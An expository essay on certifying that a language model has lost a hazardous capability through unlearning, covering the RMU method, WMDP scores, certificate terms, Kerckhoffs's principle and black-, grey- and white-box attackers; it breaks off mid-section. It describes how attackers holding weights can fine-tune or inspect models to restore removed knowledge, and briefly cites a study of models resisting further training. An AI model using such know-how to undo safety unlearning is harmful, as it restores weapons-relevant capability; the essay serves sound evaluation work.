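# Certifying that a language model has lost a capability: Kerckhoffs's principle and the attacker who holds the weights

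## Unlearning and what a certificate of removal would claim

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for editing an AI model so that it loses something it gained in training, such as the influence of certain documents, a set of facts or a skill. Researchers first developed it to meet privacy law. Some now use it for safety, to remove a dangerous capability from a language model before people can misuse it. A certificate of removal is a written judgement that the capability stays below a threshold for a named model file, a stated kind of attacker and a stated attack budget (the data, computing power, money, time and skill the attacker can use).

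### Weights, fine-tuning and release

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, from the text so far. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers. A small model such as Zephyr-7B has about seven billion of them. To train the model, a developer feeds it text, measures how badly it predicted each next word, and uses an algorithm to adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of these steps, the model predicts well, but nobody can point to the weight that holds a given document or fact. The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns it into a new list of numbers. These numbers, called activations, are the model's internal representation of the text.

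Fine-tuning is further training that starts from a model's trained weights and uses a smaller, chosen dataset. It takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and most unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual objective. An attacker can also use it to try to restore a capability that a developer removed.

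Whether an attacker has that option depends largely on how the developer releases the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights and gives users access through a service, whereas anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update made the hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month, because no one can recall copies already on other people's machines.

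### Three aims under one name

The oldest aim of unlearning is to remove the influence of particular data from a model. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, and many researchers interpret it as covering models trained on that data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that a company can delete a row from a database but cannot find and delete one training example in a model's weights. The company can train a new model without the example, but this is usually prohibitively expensive. Unlearning methods are meant to achieve the same result more cheaply.

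Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the formal version. Let $D$ be the training data. The forget set $F$ is the part of $D$ whose effect the developer wants to remove, and the retain set $R = D \setminus F$ is everything else. Training involves chance (the order of the examples, for one), so a training procedure yields a probability distribution over possible models. Write $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$ for the distribution that results from training on $R$ alone, and $\mathcal{L}(\Theta')$ for the distribution of models that the unlearning method produces. Unlearning is exact if the two are equal. It is approximate, with tolerance $\tau$, if

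$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau,$$

where $\mathrm{Dist}$ is a chosen measure of distance between sets of weights or between behaviours. A model that never trained on $F$ but is otherwise comparable is the reference model, and it serves as the standard of true absence.

A model that meets this standard may still produce outputs resembling the removed data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because its training data included people's own photographs showing the character.

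Deleting a fact is a different aim, since a fact may appear in thousands of documents and follow from thousands more. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that is meant to lose the fact that Paris is the capital of France should also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. The developer has to decide, because the training data doesn't determine the answer.

Deleting a capability, the ability to perform a class of tasks, is harder still to define. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, describe a scale of difficulty that runs from single data points, through knowledge spread over many documents, to capabilities that arise when a model combines several basic skills. A list of documents can't define a capability of this last kind, and a model may be able to rebuild it from harmless material that the developer had good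 reason to keep. Where to draw the boundary is also a matter of policy, because much of biology and computer security is useful to both attackers and defenders. Barez and colleagues expect developers to redefine the target several times as they discover new ways the harmful ability can appear.

A safety certificate still has to address capability removal, because the worry is what a person could do with the model, whichever documents the ability came from. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for data deletion and use terms such as suppression, editing or refusal for the rest, though they accept an umbrella term with clear qualifiers as a reasonable compromise. The broader usage is probably too common to reverse, but they are right that, whatever the method is called, a drop in test scores without a reference model for comparison shows only that the outputs changed.

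*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) gives a workable definition of unlearning for capabilities. The method takes a trained model, examples of the unwanted capability (the forget set) and examples of the capabilities to keep (the retain set), sometimes with extra unlabelled text. It produces a new model, which evaluators test on both the unwanted capability and the ones to keep. Here the two sets are curated samples and need not come from the training data. The reference model here is one trained on data from which the developer first removed everything directly related to the capability, so it depends on the developer's judgement of what counts as related.

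### How RMU works

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is a much-studied method of this kind. Li, Pan and colleagues designed it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Their forget set consisted of research papers on the hazardous topics for biology and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. They chose Wikitext, a collection of encyclopedia articles, as the retain set because the method worked better when the forget and retain sets had little in common.

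The procedure begins with a frozen copy of the original model, for comparison, and a choice of one fairly early layer (layer 7 in Zephyr-7B). It draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a vector of length one, and keeps it fixed throughout. It then fine-tunes the model to reduce the sum of two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\, \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2}_{\text{scramble}} \;+\; \alpha\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\, \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2}_{\text{preserve}}$$

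Here $M(t)$ is the activation at the chosen layer for the word fragment $t$. The first penalty pushes activations on forget-set text towards a vector in the random direction, with its length set by $c$. The second keeps activations on retain-set text close to the frozen copy's, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this penalty (1,200 for Zephyr-7B). The algorithm changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

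As a result, the later layers receive oversized noise when the model processes hazardous text, but nearly the same activations as before when it processes ordinary text. The noise seems to work mainly because of its size. An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject, but Li and colleagues dropped this when they found that a random vector of the same magnitude worked just as well.

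### WMDP and what a low score means

To measure the effect, the same team wrote the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The evaluator takes the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a model cannot avoid a question by refusing it. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the team asked about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a study of whether models can learn to resist further training, still includes WMDP among its tasks.

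Li and colleagues applied RMU to three models and also tracked MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects.

| Accuracy before → after RMU (%) | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
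| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Scores on hazardous questions fell most of the way to chance, while the overall MMLU score barely moved. But Zephyr-7B also lost almost all of its knowledge of introductory virology, which isn't visible in the average.

Li and colleagues take a low WMDP score to mean that a model probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but they note that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into a plan. They have some support for treating WMDP as a proxy, because Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the public biology questions as on 122 they had withheld as too sensitive to publish, both before and after RMU.

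Zephyr-7B's score of 31.2% is close to chance but above it. On 1,273 questions, a pure guesser would score within about 2.4 points of 25% nineteen times out of twenty. The surplus might come from leftover hazardous knowledge, or from general biology knowledge and clues in the wording, which a reference model would have too. There is no way to tell without a reference model's score, and that score might also be above 25%, so 25% is not necessarily the right target.

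The score also measures only how the model responds to one style of questioning. Li and colleagues concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and later researchers have often found that unlearning hides knowledge that brief fine-tuning can bring back.

### The parts of a certificate

These gaps suggest what a certificate would have to contain. The entries below are invented, to show the form; nobody has issued this certificate.

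| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model file | Zephyr-7B after RMU, with a digital fingerprint of the exact weights |
| Capability and measure | Hazardous biology knowledge, as accuracy on WMDP biology |
| Threshold | At most 35% correct |
| Threat model | A member of the public who can only send prompts to a hosted model |
| Attack budget | One week of work and 10,000 prompts |
| Permitted damage | At most 2 points lost on MMLU overall and 5 on any one subject |
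| Period of validity | One year, or until the developer changes the file |

On the published scores, Zephyr-7B would meet the threshold in ordinary questioning but fail this certificate, because its loss in virology exceeds the permitted damage. An issuer who set no limit on damage, or who checked only the average, would have passed it. Such a loss can affect safety as well as usefulness. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may be worse at spotting and avoiding them.

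The exact file matters because small changes to it can undo the unlearning. Yoon and colleagues cite evidence that quantization, a routine way of shrinking a model by rounding its weights, can expose information that seemed gone. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore proposes checking the file a developer is about to release, after any rounding, against terms the developer declared beforehand. Declaring the terms in advance is as important as the check, since a developer who picks the threshold after seeing the scores can always pass.

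A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026), a paper on image-retrieval models, argues that a guarantee covers "one artifact under one release policy", and that an attack result is meaningless unless both are specified. For example, Li and colleagues placed fine-tuning after unlearning outside RMU's threat model, reasoning that the provider of a hosted model can always apply unlearning last, just before serving it. They also wrote that RMU does not address relearning in open-weight models. The same model file could therefore pass certification for hosting and fail it for open release. The threat model must also state the attacker's budget, because a larger budget gives more room for attack, as *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found for image generators.

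As for how long a certificate stays valid, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that tests on a model do not establish that a capability will stay removed after later updates, or when the model is part of a larger system that may draw on outside documents and memory. When a certificate expires, the developer of a hosted model can retest the model and withdraw it if it fails. An expiry date has little practical force for an open-weight model, because copies stay in circulation.

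### Who would rely on one

The developer needs an answer first, to decide whether and how to release a model. The developer can often reverse a mistake if the model is hosted, but not once its weights are public.

A regulator would want to compare certificates from different developers, which requires everyone to assume the same attacker. That is some way off. Casper and colleagues found no standard procedure for testing how well models resist tampering, and knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. Policymakers have already shown interest in unlearning. The scientific report for the AI Seoul Summit, which Bogen and colleagues quote with some scepticism, told governments that unlearning can help remove capabilities useful for weapons and cyberattacks.

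If a company builds a product on another developer's hosted model without changing it, the developer's certificate may cover that use. If the company downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on its own customer records, the certificate no longer applies because the company is running a different file.

These users face different attackers, and most of the available evidence concerns the weakest one. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that most published evaluations assume an attacker who can only send prompts and see replies. An attacker who holds the weights can also examine the activations, change the weights and run any test as often as their budget allows. A certificate against that attacker would be much more valuable but much harder to obtain, and it might be unnecessary for a model that never leaves the developer's servers, since no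 such attacker may exist.

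## Kerckhoffs's principle and the black-box and white-box attackers

Cryptographers usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle when deciding which attacker to assume. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) defines it as the rule that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, while everything else, including the method, counts as public knowledge. A cipher is a method of turning a readable message (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext). The key is a secret setting, often a word or a number, shared by sender and receiver, that determines how the method scrambles the message. AI researchers have borrowed this principle from cryptography and the terms "black-box" and "white-box" from software testing. All three originally had narrower meanings than people tend to give them when discussing models.

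### The six requirements of 1883

Auguste Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. The French army of his day relied on a codebook, a dictionary of secret equivalents for words and phrases, and he thought this a poor choice. A few people who exchange letters for a short time can use almost any ingenious trick. An army needs one system for all its commanders, for an indefinite period, and they cannot easily change their arrangements in the field. For that case Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), set six requirements:

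1. The system must be practically, if not mathematically, indecipherable.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.
3. Correspondents must be able to communicate and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. The system must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
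6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

Kerckhoffs wrote that everyone accepted the last three requirements but that the first three were in dispute. Some experts held that a wartime order matters for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs replied that many secrets last longer, such as a message from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. He added that an enemy who has broken one message can instantly read every other message in the same key. He had reason to worry about the ciphers in use. An enciphered dispatch had once reached the war ministry while the head of the cipher office was away, and a staff officer broke it without the key in a few hours.

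Kerckhoffs conceded that no system could meet his second requirement and also be mathematically unbreakable. He claimed only that such a system could be unbreakable in practice, so its security depends on the enemy's time and skill.

The second requirement is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of the tables, dictionaries and machines, and expressly excluded the key. He argued that even without traitors, the enemy may capture the equipment in any engagement if many officers carry it. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet, which helped his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. An Austrian colonel, Fleissner, had improved the grille, a plate with holes used to rearrange the letters of a message, until it seemed indecipherable. Kerckhoffs still rejected it for use in war, because it was safe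 only while the enemy did not have the plate.

Kerckhoffs was more cautious about the third requirement than later summaries suggest. The experts who would tolerate a weak cipher had argued that correspondents could always change the key. Kerckhoffs agreed that they must be able to change it, but called this a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on in the confusion of a long campaign. A replaceable key therefore limits the damage from a loss, but it does not justify using a cipher that the enemy can break.

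Petitcolas concludes from the second and third requirements that every secret is a possible point of failure, and that designers should therefore keep secrets few and easy to replace.

### Shannon's maxim and open design

The American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), gave the idea a mathematical form. He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations $T_1, \dots, T_m$, one for each key, together with the probability $p_i$ that the sender chooses key $i$. The sender turns the message $M$ into the ciphertext

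$$E = T_i M,$$

and the receiver, who knows $i$, applies the inverse $T_i^{-1}$. Shannon then assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", a phrase that cryptographers call Shannon's maxim. The enemy knows every transformation and every probability, and lacks only the value of $i$.

Shannon expected readers to object that real code-breakers often don't know the system, and he gave two answers. The first was that his definition already allows for such ignorance. If the enemy is unsure which of three types of cipher the sender used, the choice of type becomes part of the key. This gives a rough measure of how much a secret design helps. If the three types are equally likely and each has the same number of keys, keeping the type secret triples the number of possibilities, which is less than adding one digit to a numerical key would do. A novel design would help more, but only until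 someone discovers it. Shannon's second answer was that assuming the enemy knows the system is "pessimistic and hence safe", and in the long run realistic, since a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

He also described the limiting case of a system with only one key, which has no secrecy because the enemy knows everything the receiver knows and can apply the same inverse.

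Perfect secrecy is the other extreme, where an enemy who intercepts a ciphertext learns nothing new about which message the sender wrote. Shannon proved that this is possible, but only if there are at least as many keys as possible messages. Kerckhoffs had been right about the systems he had in mind, since an officer cannot memorise a key long enough to keep a whole campaign's traffic perfectly secret.

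In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the rule from ciphers to computers. Under open design, one of their eight design principles, a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, and never on the attacker's ignorance of how it works. They gave three reasons. Many reviewers can examine an open mechanism without weakening it. A sceptical user can check that it is adequate before relying on it. And nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, still showed computer-security students the original page four decades later.

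The computer scientist Steven Bellovin put the principle more plainly in the online forum RISKS Digest (2009): "design your system assuming that your opponents know it in detail". A former official of the US National Security Agency had told him that the agency assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

The principle is that security may rest only on a small secret that its holder can replace. The secret should be small because small things are easier to guard. As Bellovin explained on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2009), cryptography replaces the problem of securing a communication line with that of securing a key, and a few keys are easier to protect than many kilometres of wire. The secret should be replaceable because some keys will leak anyway, and a key is far easier to replace than a whole system.

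### What the principle leaves out

Kerckhoffs's principle does not require a system to stay secure against an attacker who has the key, and no cipher could. In Shannon's account, the key is the only thing the receiver knows that the enemy does not, so an enemy who has it can read the messages as easily as the receiver can.

The principle also does not cover an attacker who can alter the system that the defender is using. The enemy in Kerckhoffs's article captures equipment and studies it. None of the six requirements would help against an enemy who tampered with a French officer's own machine before he used it. Defenders need other protections against tampering, such as locks, seals and inspections. Computer security has long treated the power to read a system and the power to alter it separately. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, for example, illustrates the word "permission" by contrasting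 permission to read with permission to write.

The principle also allows a design to be kept secret, as long as security doesn't depend on it. Bellovin saw nothing wrong with secrecy as an additional obstacle. British code-breakers attacking Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, were delayed because they didn't know how the keyboard was wired to the rotors. In an earlier issue of RISKS Digest (2009), Bellovin wrote that breaking a cipher is probably much harder without knowing the algorithm, though people have done it. Saltzer and Schroeder reported a similar view among military specialists, who agreed that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance but still wanted its design kept secret. An attacker who doesn't know the design has to experiment, which takes more effort and increases the risk of getting caught.

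The usual reply is that secrecy also keeps out people who would have helped. In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued that hidden flaws are less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited, and that criminals sometimes learn of a flaw long before most defenders do. Bellovin later qualified this, writing that published source code is probably more secure, but only if enough competent and well-meaning people examine it. He noted that serious flaws had survived for a long time in open programs.

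Part of this dispute comes from the slogan "no security through obscurity". In CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, a co-author of an early handbook on Unix security accepts some of the blame for spreading the phrase and restates the original, narrower point about mechanisms whose strength depends on a secret algorithm. *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* (Schneier, 2002) instead derives from Kerckhoffs a rule to use published algorithms. Bellovin objected that Kerckhoffs never advocated publication. This is true of the second requirement as written, but two pages later Kerckhoffs urged the ministry to give up secret methods altogether and accept only a procedure that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries were welcome to copy. He thought that officers who had studied code-breaking would stop making the blunders that give away the keys of even the best ciphers.

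Both sides can accept a certificate for which the evaluator tests the system as if the attacker knew the design, while the developer may still keep the design secret to slow real attackers down. The delay should not count towards the certified result, because nobody can predict how long it will last, and the developer cannot make the design secret again after a leak.

### Black, grey and white boxes

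The terms "black box" and "white box" come from software testing, where they describe what a tester knows. *Black box testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, covers tests that assume no knowledge of a product's internal structure. The tester supplies inputs and checks outputs. NIST's *White Box Testing* requires "explicit and substantial knowledge" of the product's internal structure and implementation. A white-box tester typically reads the source code to decide which tests to run. In grey-box testing, according to TechTarget's *white box testing*, the tester knows only some of the code's structure. None of these definitions includes changing the product.

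For language models, the same terms describe an attacker's access. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and see replies. A grey-box attacker has partial access, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or a service that fine-tunes the model on a customer's data. A white-box attacker holds the weights and can therefore also change their copy of them, an ability that software testers did not mean by the term.

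Cryptographers had already extended the term in a similar way. *A White-Box DES Implementation for DRM Applications* (Chow, Eisen and colleagues, 2002) describes software that limits what customers can do with the films or music they buy. The software has to decrypt the files on the customer's own computer, so a customer who attacks it holds the ciphertext, the program and the key hidden inside it. The paper calls this the white-box attack context. A companion paper (Chow, Eisen and colleagues, 2002) explains why ordinary software can't protect the key in this setting. The key has to be in memory at some point, and an attacker can search for it, because keys look more random than other data, or watch the program run with a debugger.

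White-box cryptography is meant to blend the key into the program so thoroughly that nobody can extract it. Defenders have done badly in public contests. According to *White box cryptography*, an online encyclopedia entry, attackers broke all 97 programs submitted to a 2021 contest within two days. In 2024 they broke all 47, the strongest after almost five days. In an earlier contest, three of 27 programs survived the competition but were broken 51 days after publication. Contest entries may be weaker than the best commercial products, and designs that tie the program to a particular piece of hardware have better prospects. Still, secrets stored inside something the attacker fully controls have a poor record, and Kerckhoffs never required a system to withstand such an attacker, because he assumed the enemy would have the machine but not the key.

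### Four dials

"White-box" can thus mean that the attacker knows the model's design, can inspect its internals, or can modify them. A threat model is clearer if it specifies the degree of each separately, along with the attacker's resources.

- **Knowledge of the method** is what the attacker knows about how the system works. For an unlearned model this includes which unlearning method the developer used, on which layers and with what forget set.
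- **Read access** is the ability to inspect the weights and the activations.
- **Write access** is the ability to change them.
- **Budget** is the attack budget that a certificate has to state.

The dials move independently more often than the box terms suggest:

| Attacker | Knowledge of the method | Read access | Write access | What limits the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted model, method undisclosed | Little | None | None | Usage limits, fees, account bans |
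| The same user after the developer publishes the method | Full | None | None | The same |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Varies | None | Partial, through the service | Fees, and the provider's checks on the data |
| Auditor working on the developer's premises | Full | Full | None | Length of the visit |
| Anyone who downloads an open-weight model | Whatever the developer has published | Full | Full, on their own copy | Their own hardware, money and skill |

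The fine-tuning customer can change the weights without seeing them, while the auditor can see them but not change them. Calling both "grey-box" would hide this difference, and a test designed for one could miss what the other can do. By itself, Kerckhoffs's principle only moves the user of a hosted model from the first row to the second.

Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows the system's full design and can read every part of it except the key, since an enemy who captures the machine can inspect it but won't find the key inside. The principle assumes nothing about write access or budget. An evaluator who wants to assume full write access therefore needs a separate reason, such as the developer's plan to publish the weights.

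### The attack models of cryptanalysis

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break ciphers. Its practitioners normally assume that the attacker knows the method, as Kerckhoffs required, and then grade attackers by what else they can obtain:

| Attack model | What the attacker can obtain |
|---|---|
| Ciphertext-only | Intercepted ciphertexts |
| Known-plaintext | Some ciphertexts along with the messages they stand for |
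| Chosen-plaintext | The ciphertexts of messages the attacker picks |
| Adaptive chosen-plaintext | The same, with each new message picked in the light of earlier results |
| Chosen-ciphertext | The decryptions of ciphertexts the attacker picks |
| Side-channel | Physical traces of the device at work, such as timing or power use |

A "lunchtime attack" restricts the attacker's budget by allowing such access only for a limited period, as if the attacker had found a colleague's computer unlocked over lunch.

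Every attack model in the table except the last concerns only inputs and outputs, so a software tester would call these attackers black-box, although some are far stronger than others. Cryptographers call side-channel attackers grey-box because they get a partial view of the inside. Someone prompting a chatbot most resembles the adaptive chosen-plaintext attacker, because they choose each prompt after reading the last reply. A public-key cipher must at least withstand chosen-plaintext attacks, because anyone can encipher a message with it. Likewise, anyone certifying a language model that is open to the public should at least assume an attacker who adapts. A fixed list of questions such as WMDP doesn't simulate such an attacker, because the evaluator writes the questions before seeing any of the model's answers.

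### One cipher, several attackers

A toy cipher shows how much each dial's setting matters. The key is four numbers from 0 to 25, and the machine moves each letter of a four-letter message forward through the alphabet by the corresponding number, returning to A after Z. With the key (3, 19, 7, 11), the order HOLD becomes KHSO. There are $26^4 = 456{,}976$ equally likely keys. Every attacker below knows exactly how the machine works.

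| What the attacker has | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KHSO, and a captured machine with no key set | Tries every key | Learns nothing: every four-letter message fits |
| KHSO, and the knowledge that it meant HOLD | Subtracts one from the other | Gets the key |
| The chance to have one message enciphered | Submits AAAA and receives DTHL | Gets the key, since A moved by 3 is D, and so on |
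| A look at the settings of the machine in use | Reads them | Gets the key with no calculation |
| Control of the settings, without seeing the old ones | Sets all four to zero | Later messages go out unscrambled, but KHSO stays secret |

In the first row, the attacker knows the whole design and has unlimited time, but still cannot tell whether the order was HOLD or MOVE, because the key (24, 19, 23, 10) turns MOVE into KHSO as well. This is Shannon's perfect secrecy, and it holds only if the sender uses each key once. In the second row, the sender reuses the key, so an attacker who guesses one message can read all the others, as Kerckhoffs warned. In the last two rows, the attacker with read access can decipher past messages, while the attacker with write access can expose only future ones.

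Budget starts to matter when the sender applies the same four numbers over and over to a longer message. Shannon estimated how much ciphertext an attacker needs before only one solution is likely to make sense: the size of the key divided by the redundancy of the language, which is about 0.7 decimal digits per letter in English. Here this gives

$$\frac{\log_{10} 456{,}976}{0.7} \approx \frac{5.66}{0.7} \approx 8 \text{ letters.}$$

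Beyond that length, the secret is safe only if trying every key takes too long. A clerk who tried one key a minute, day and night, would need up to 317 days, while a computer testing a million keys a second would need less than half a second. Skill can matter as much as speed. With a few hundred letters of ciphertext, a trained clerk would notice that each of the four numbers affects only every fourth letter. He could then solve for the numbers one at a time by looking for the common letters of English, which takes at most 4 × 26 = 104 trials.

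If the sender learns that an attacker has worked out the key from old messages, changing the key solves the immediate problem, and the sender can keep using the same machine. But a new key doesn't help while an attacker can still read or change the machine's settings, so the sender has to regain control of the machine first.

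## Does Kerckhoffs's principle apply to a model with no secret key?

Kerckhoffs's principle lets a designer rely only on the key being secret. An unlearned model has no key, so it is unclear what the principle requires of a developer who wants to certify one. The principle supports part of the case for assuming that an attacker holds the weights. The rest depends on how the developer releases the model and what attackers can do with a copy.

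### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the case for white-box certification has four premises:

1. A certificate should hold against the attackers the model will meet.
2. The unlearning method will become known.
3. The attackers will hold the weights and can change them.
4. Tests on outputs alone say nothing about attackers who can change the weights.

If all four are true, an evaluator has to test the model with both read and write access to its weights.

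Kerckhoffs's principle supports only the claim that the method will become known. That claim is easy to accept for unlearning, because Li and colleagues published RMU along with the layers and settings they used, and employees who know a private method may leave or talk. But knowing that a developer applied RMU at layer 7 doesn't give an attacker the resulting seven billion weights.

Attackers can hold the weights if the developer releases them or, for a hosted model, if someone steals or leaks the file. Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule about ciphers and can't be used to estimate how likely that is. Some unlearning researchers already treat knowledge of the method and access to the weights as separate assumptions. *WARP* (2025), which studies whether attackers can identify the records a model has unlearned, assumes that the attacker knows the unlearning algorithm and all its settings. It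 then considers both an attacker who can only query the model and one who can also read its weights.

An output test can show that a model fails against an attacker who holds the weights, because if the model answers hazardous questions when asked plainly, that attacker can ask them too. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the model would withstand that attacker, since two models can give the same answers and respond very differently to fine-tuning.

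### How machine learning adopted the principle

The principle entered machine learning mainly through research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. For example, a photograph can be altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but an image classifier mislabels it. Researchers proposed many defences, but others broke most of them soon after publication. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) blamed much of this on poor testing and wrote a guide to testing defences better, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

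They advise evaluators to assume that the attacker fully knows how the defence works, even if the attacker can only query the model, because it is unreasonable to expect the algorithm to stay secret. They also see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Standard attacks were tuned to older defences and may fail against a new one for trivial reasons, so the evaluator has to design attacks for the defence under test.

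*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) describes a test of this kind on a method that overwrites people's private details. In one experiment, the attacker knew the details of four of the five protected people and retrained the model until it recalled all four perfectly, but it still revealed nothing about the fifth. In another, an attacker who knew the exact overwriting data and learning rate tried to reverse the overwriting, and the model answered with gibberish. Disclosing the method gave these attackers no advantage. However, five people's details are a much smaller target than a branch of biology, and a different attack might have worked better.

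Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep a small amount of information secret, generally on the conditions that the defender can easily replace it if it leaks and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input are acceptable, provided the attacker is assumed to know their distribution. Adding a fixed random vector to every output is unacceptable because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

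RMU pushes activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction, which a developer might hope to keep secret. In an open-weight model, that direction would fail both conditions, because an attacker can estimate it from the activations and the developer can't change it in copies that people have already downloaded.

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues use "white-box" to mean complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. They exclude attacks that flip bits in the weights, because no defence against adversarial examples could survive them. By contrast, the white-box attacker in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) downloads the weights and fine-tunes them, so the 2019 guide does not support tests like this one, which give the attacker write access.

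Two of the guide's rules do carry over. First, researchers should judge a defence by the threat model its designers stated. Restoring knowledge by fine-tuning therefore did not defeat RMU for the purpose Li and colleagues had stated, though it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to publish the weights. Second, evaluators should check their own attacks. An attacker with more access can do everything a weaker one can, so if attacks that use the model's internals succeed less often than attacks that use only its outputs, the attacks on the internals are probably flawed. Similarly, an evaluator who recovers less by fine-tuning an unlearned model than by prompting it should suspect that the fine-tuning was done badly.

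### What changes without a key

An open-weight model is like Shannon's cipher with only one key, because the public and the attackers all download the same file. The missing-key objection is that security under Kerckhoffs's principle rests on a key alone, and an open-weight model has no secret key.

The objection is right that the promise can't carry over, but the prohibition on relying on a secret method still applies and becomes stricter. Once the developer has published the weights and has no key, a certificate may not depend on the secrecy of anything.

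A model with no secret key can meet Kerckhoffs's second requirement only if unlearning removes the capability instead of hiding it. A cipher needs a key because the message still exists and the receiver must be able to recover it. Unlearning is supposed to leave nothing to recover. If it succeeded, an attacker could know the method, the forget set and every weight, and still do no better than with a reference model that never had the capability. It would then meet the requirement more fully than any cipher, since there would be no secret to lose.

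*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) turns this idea into a cryptographic security game. The attacker receives a description of the unlearning method and access to two models in random order, the unlearned model and a control that never trained on the forget set. The attacker must then say which is which. In the white-box version the attacker gets the models themselves, and in the black-box version can only query them. Unlearning succeeds if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance. The order of the models is the only secret in the game, and the developer's protection doesn't depend on it.

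The game is a poor substitute for a capability certificate. A method that wipes the model and starts again from random weights wins trivially, so a certificate would need a separate condition on usefulness. The game can also be too demanding. RMU leaves unusually large activations on hazardous text, so an attacker with read access could recognise that the model has been unlearned, but this doesn't mean the attacker could recover what was removed.

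The two kinds of attacker also differ in what they gain from altering their own copy. An enemy who captured a cipher machine with no key set could rewire it however he liked and be no closer to reading a French dispatch. But if someone fine-tunes an unlearned model and it then answers hazardous questions, the attack has succeeded, even if every other copy is unchanged. Kerckhoffs had no reason to consider this kind of write access, so the fact that he didn't discuss it doesn't justify leaving it out of a certificate.

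### Ciphers with the key inside

White-box cryptography is a closer relative than the ciphers of 1883, because the attacker holds the whole program, key included. The attacker can also alter the program while it runs, and here that does help, because errors introduced on purpose can expose the key. Bos, Hubain and colleagues (2016), in *Design de cryptographie white-box*, reviewed the published attempts to protect two standard ciphers, DES and AES:

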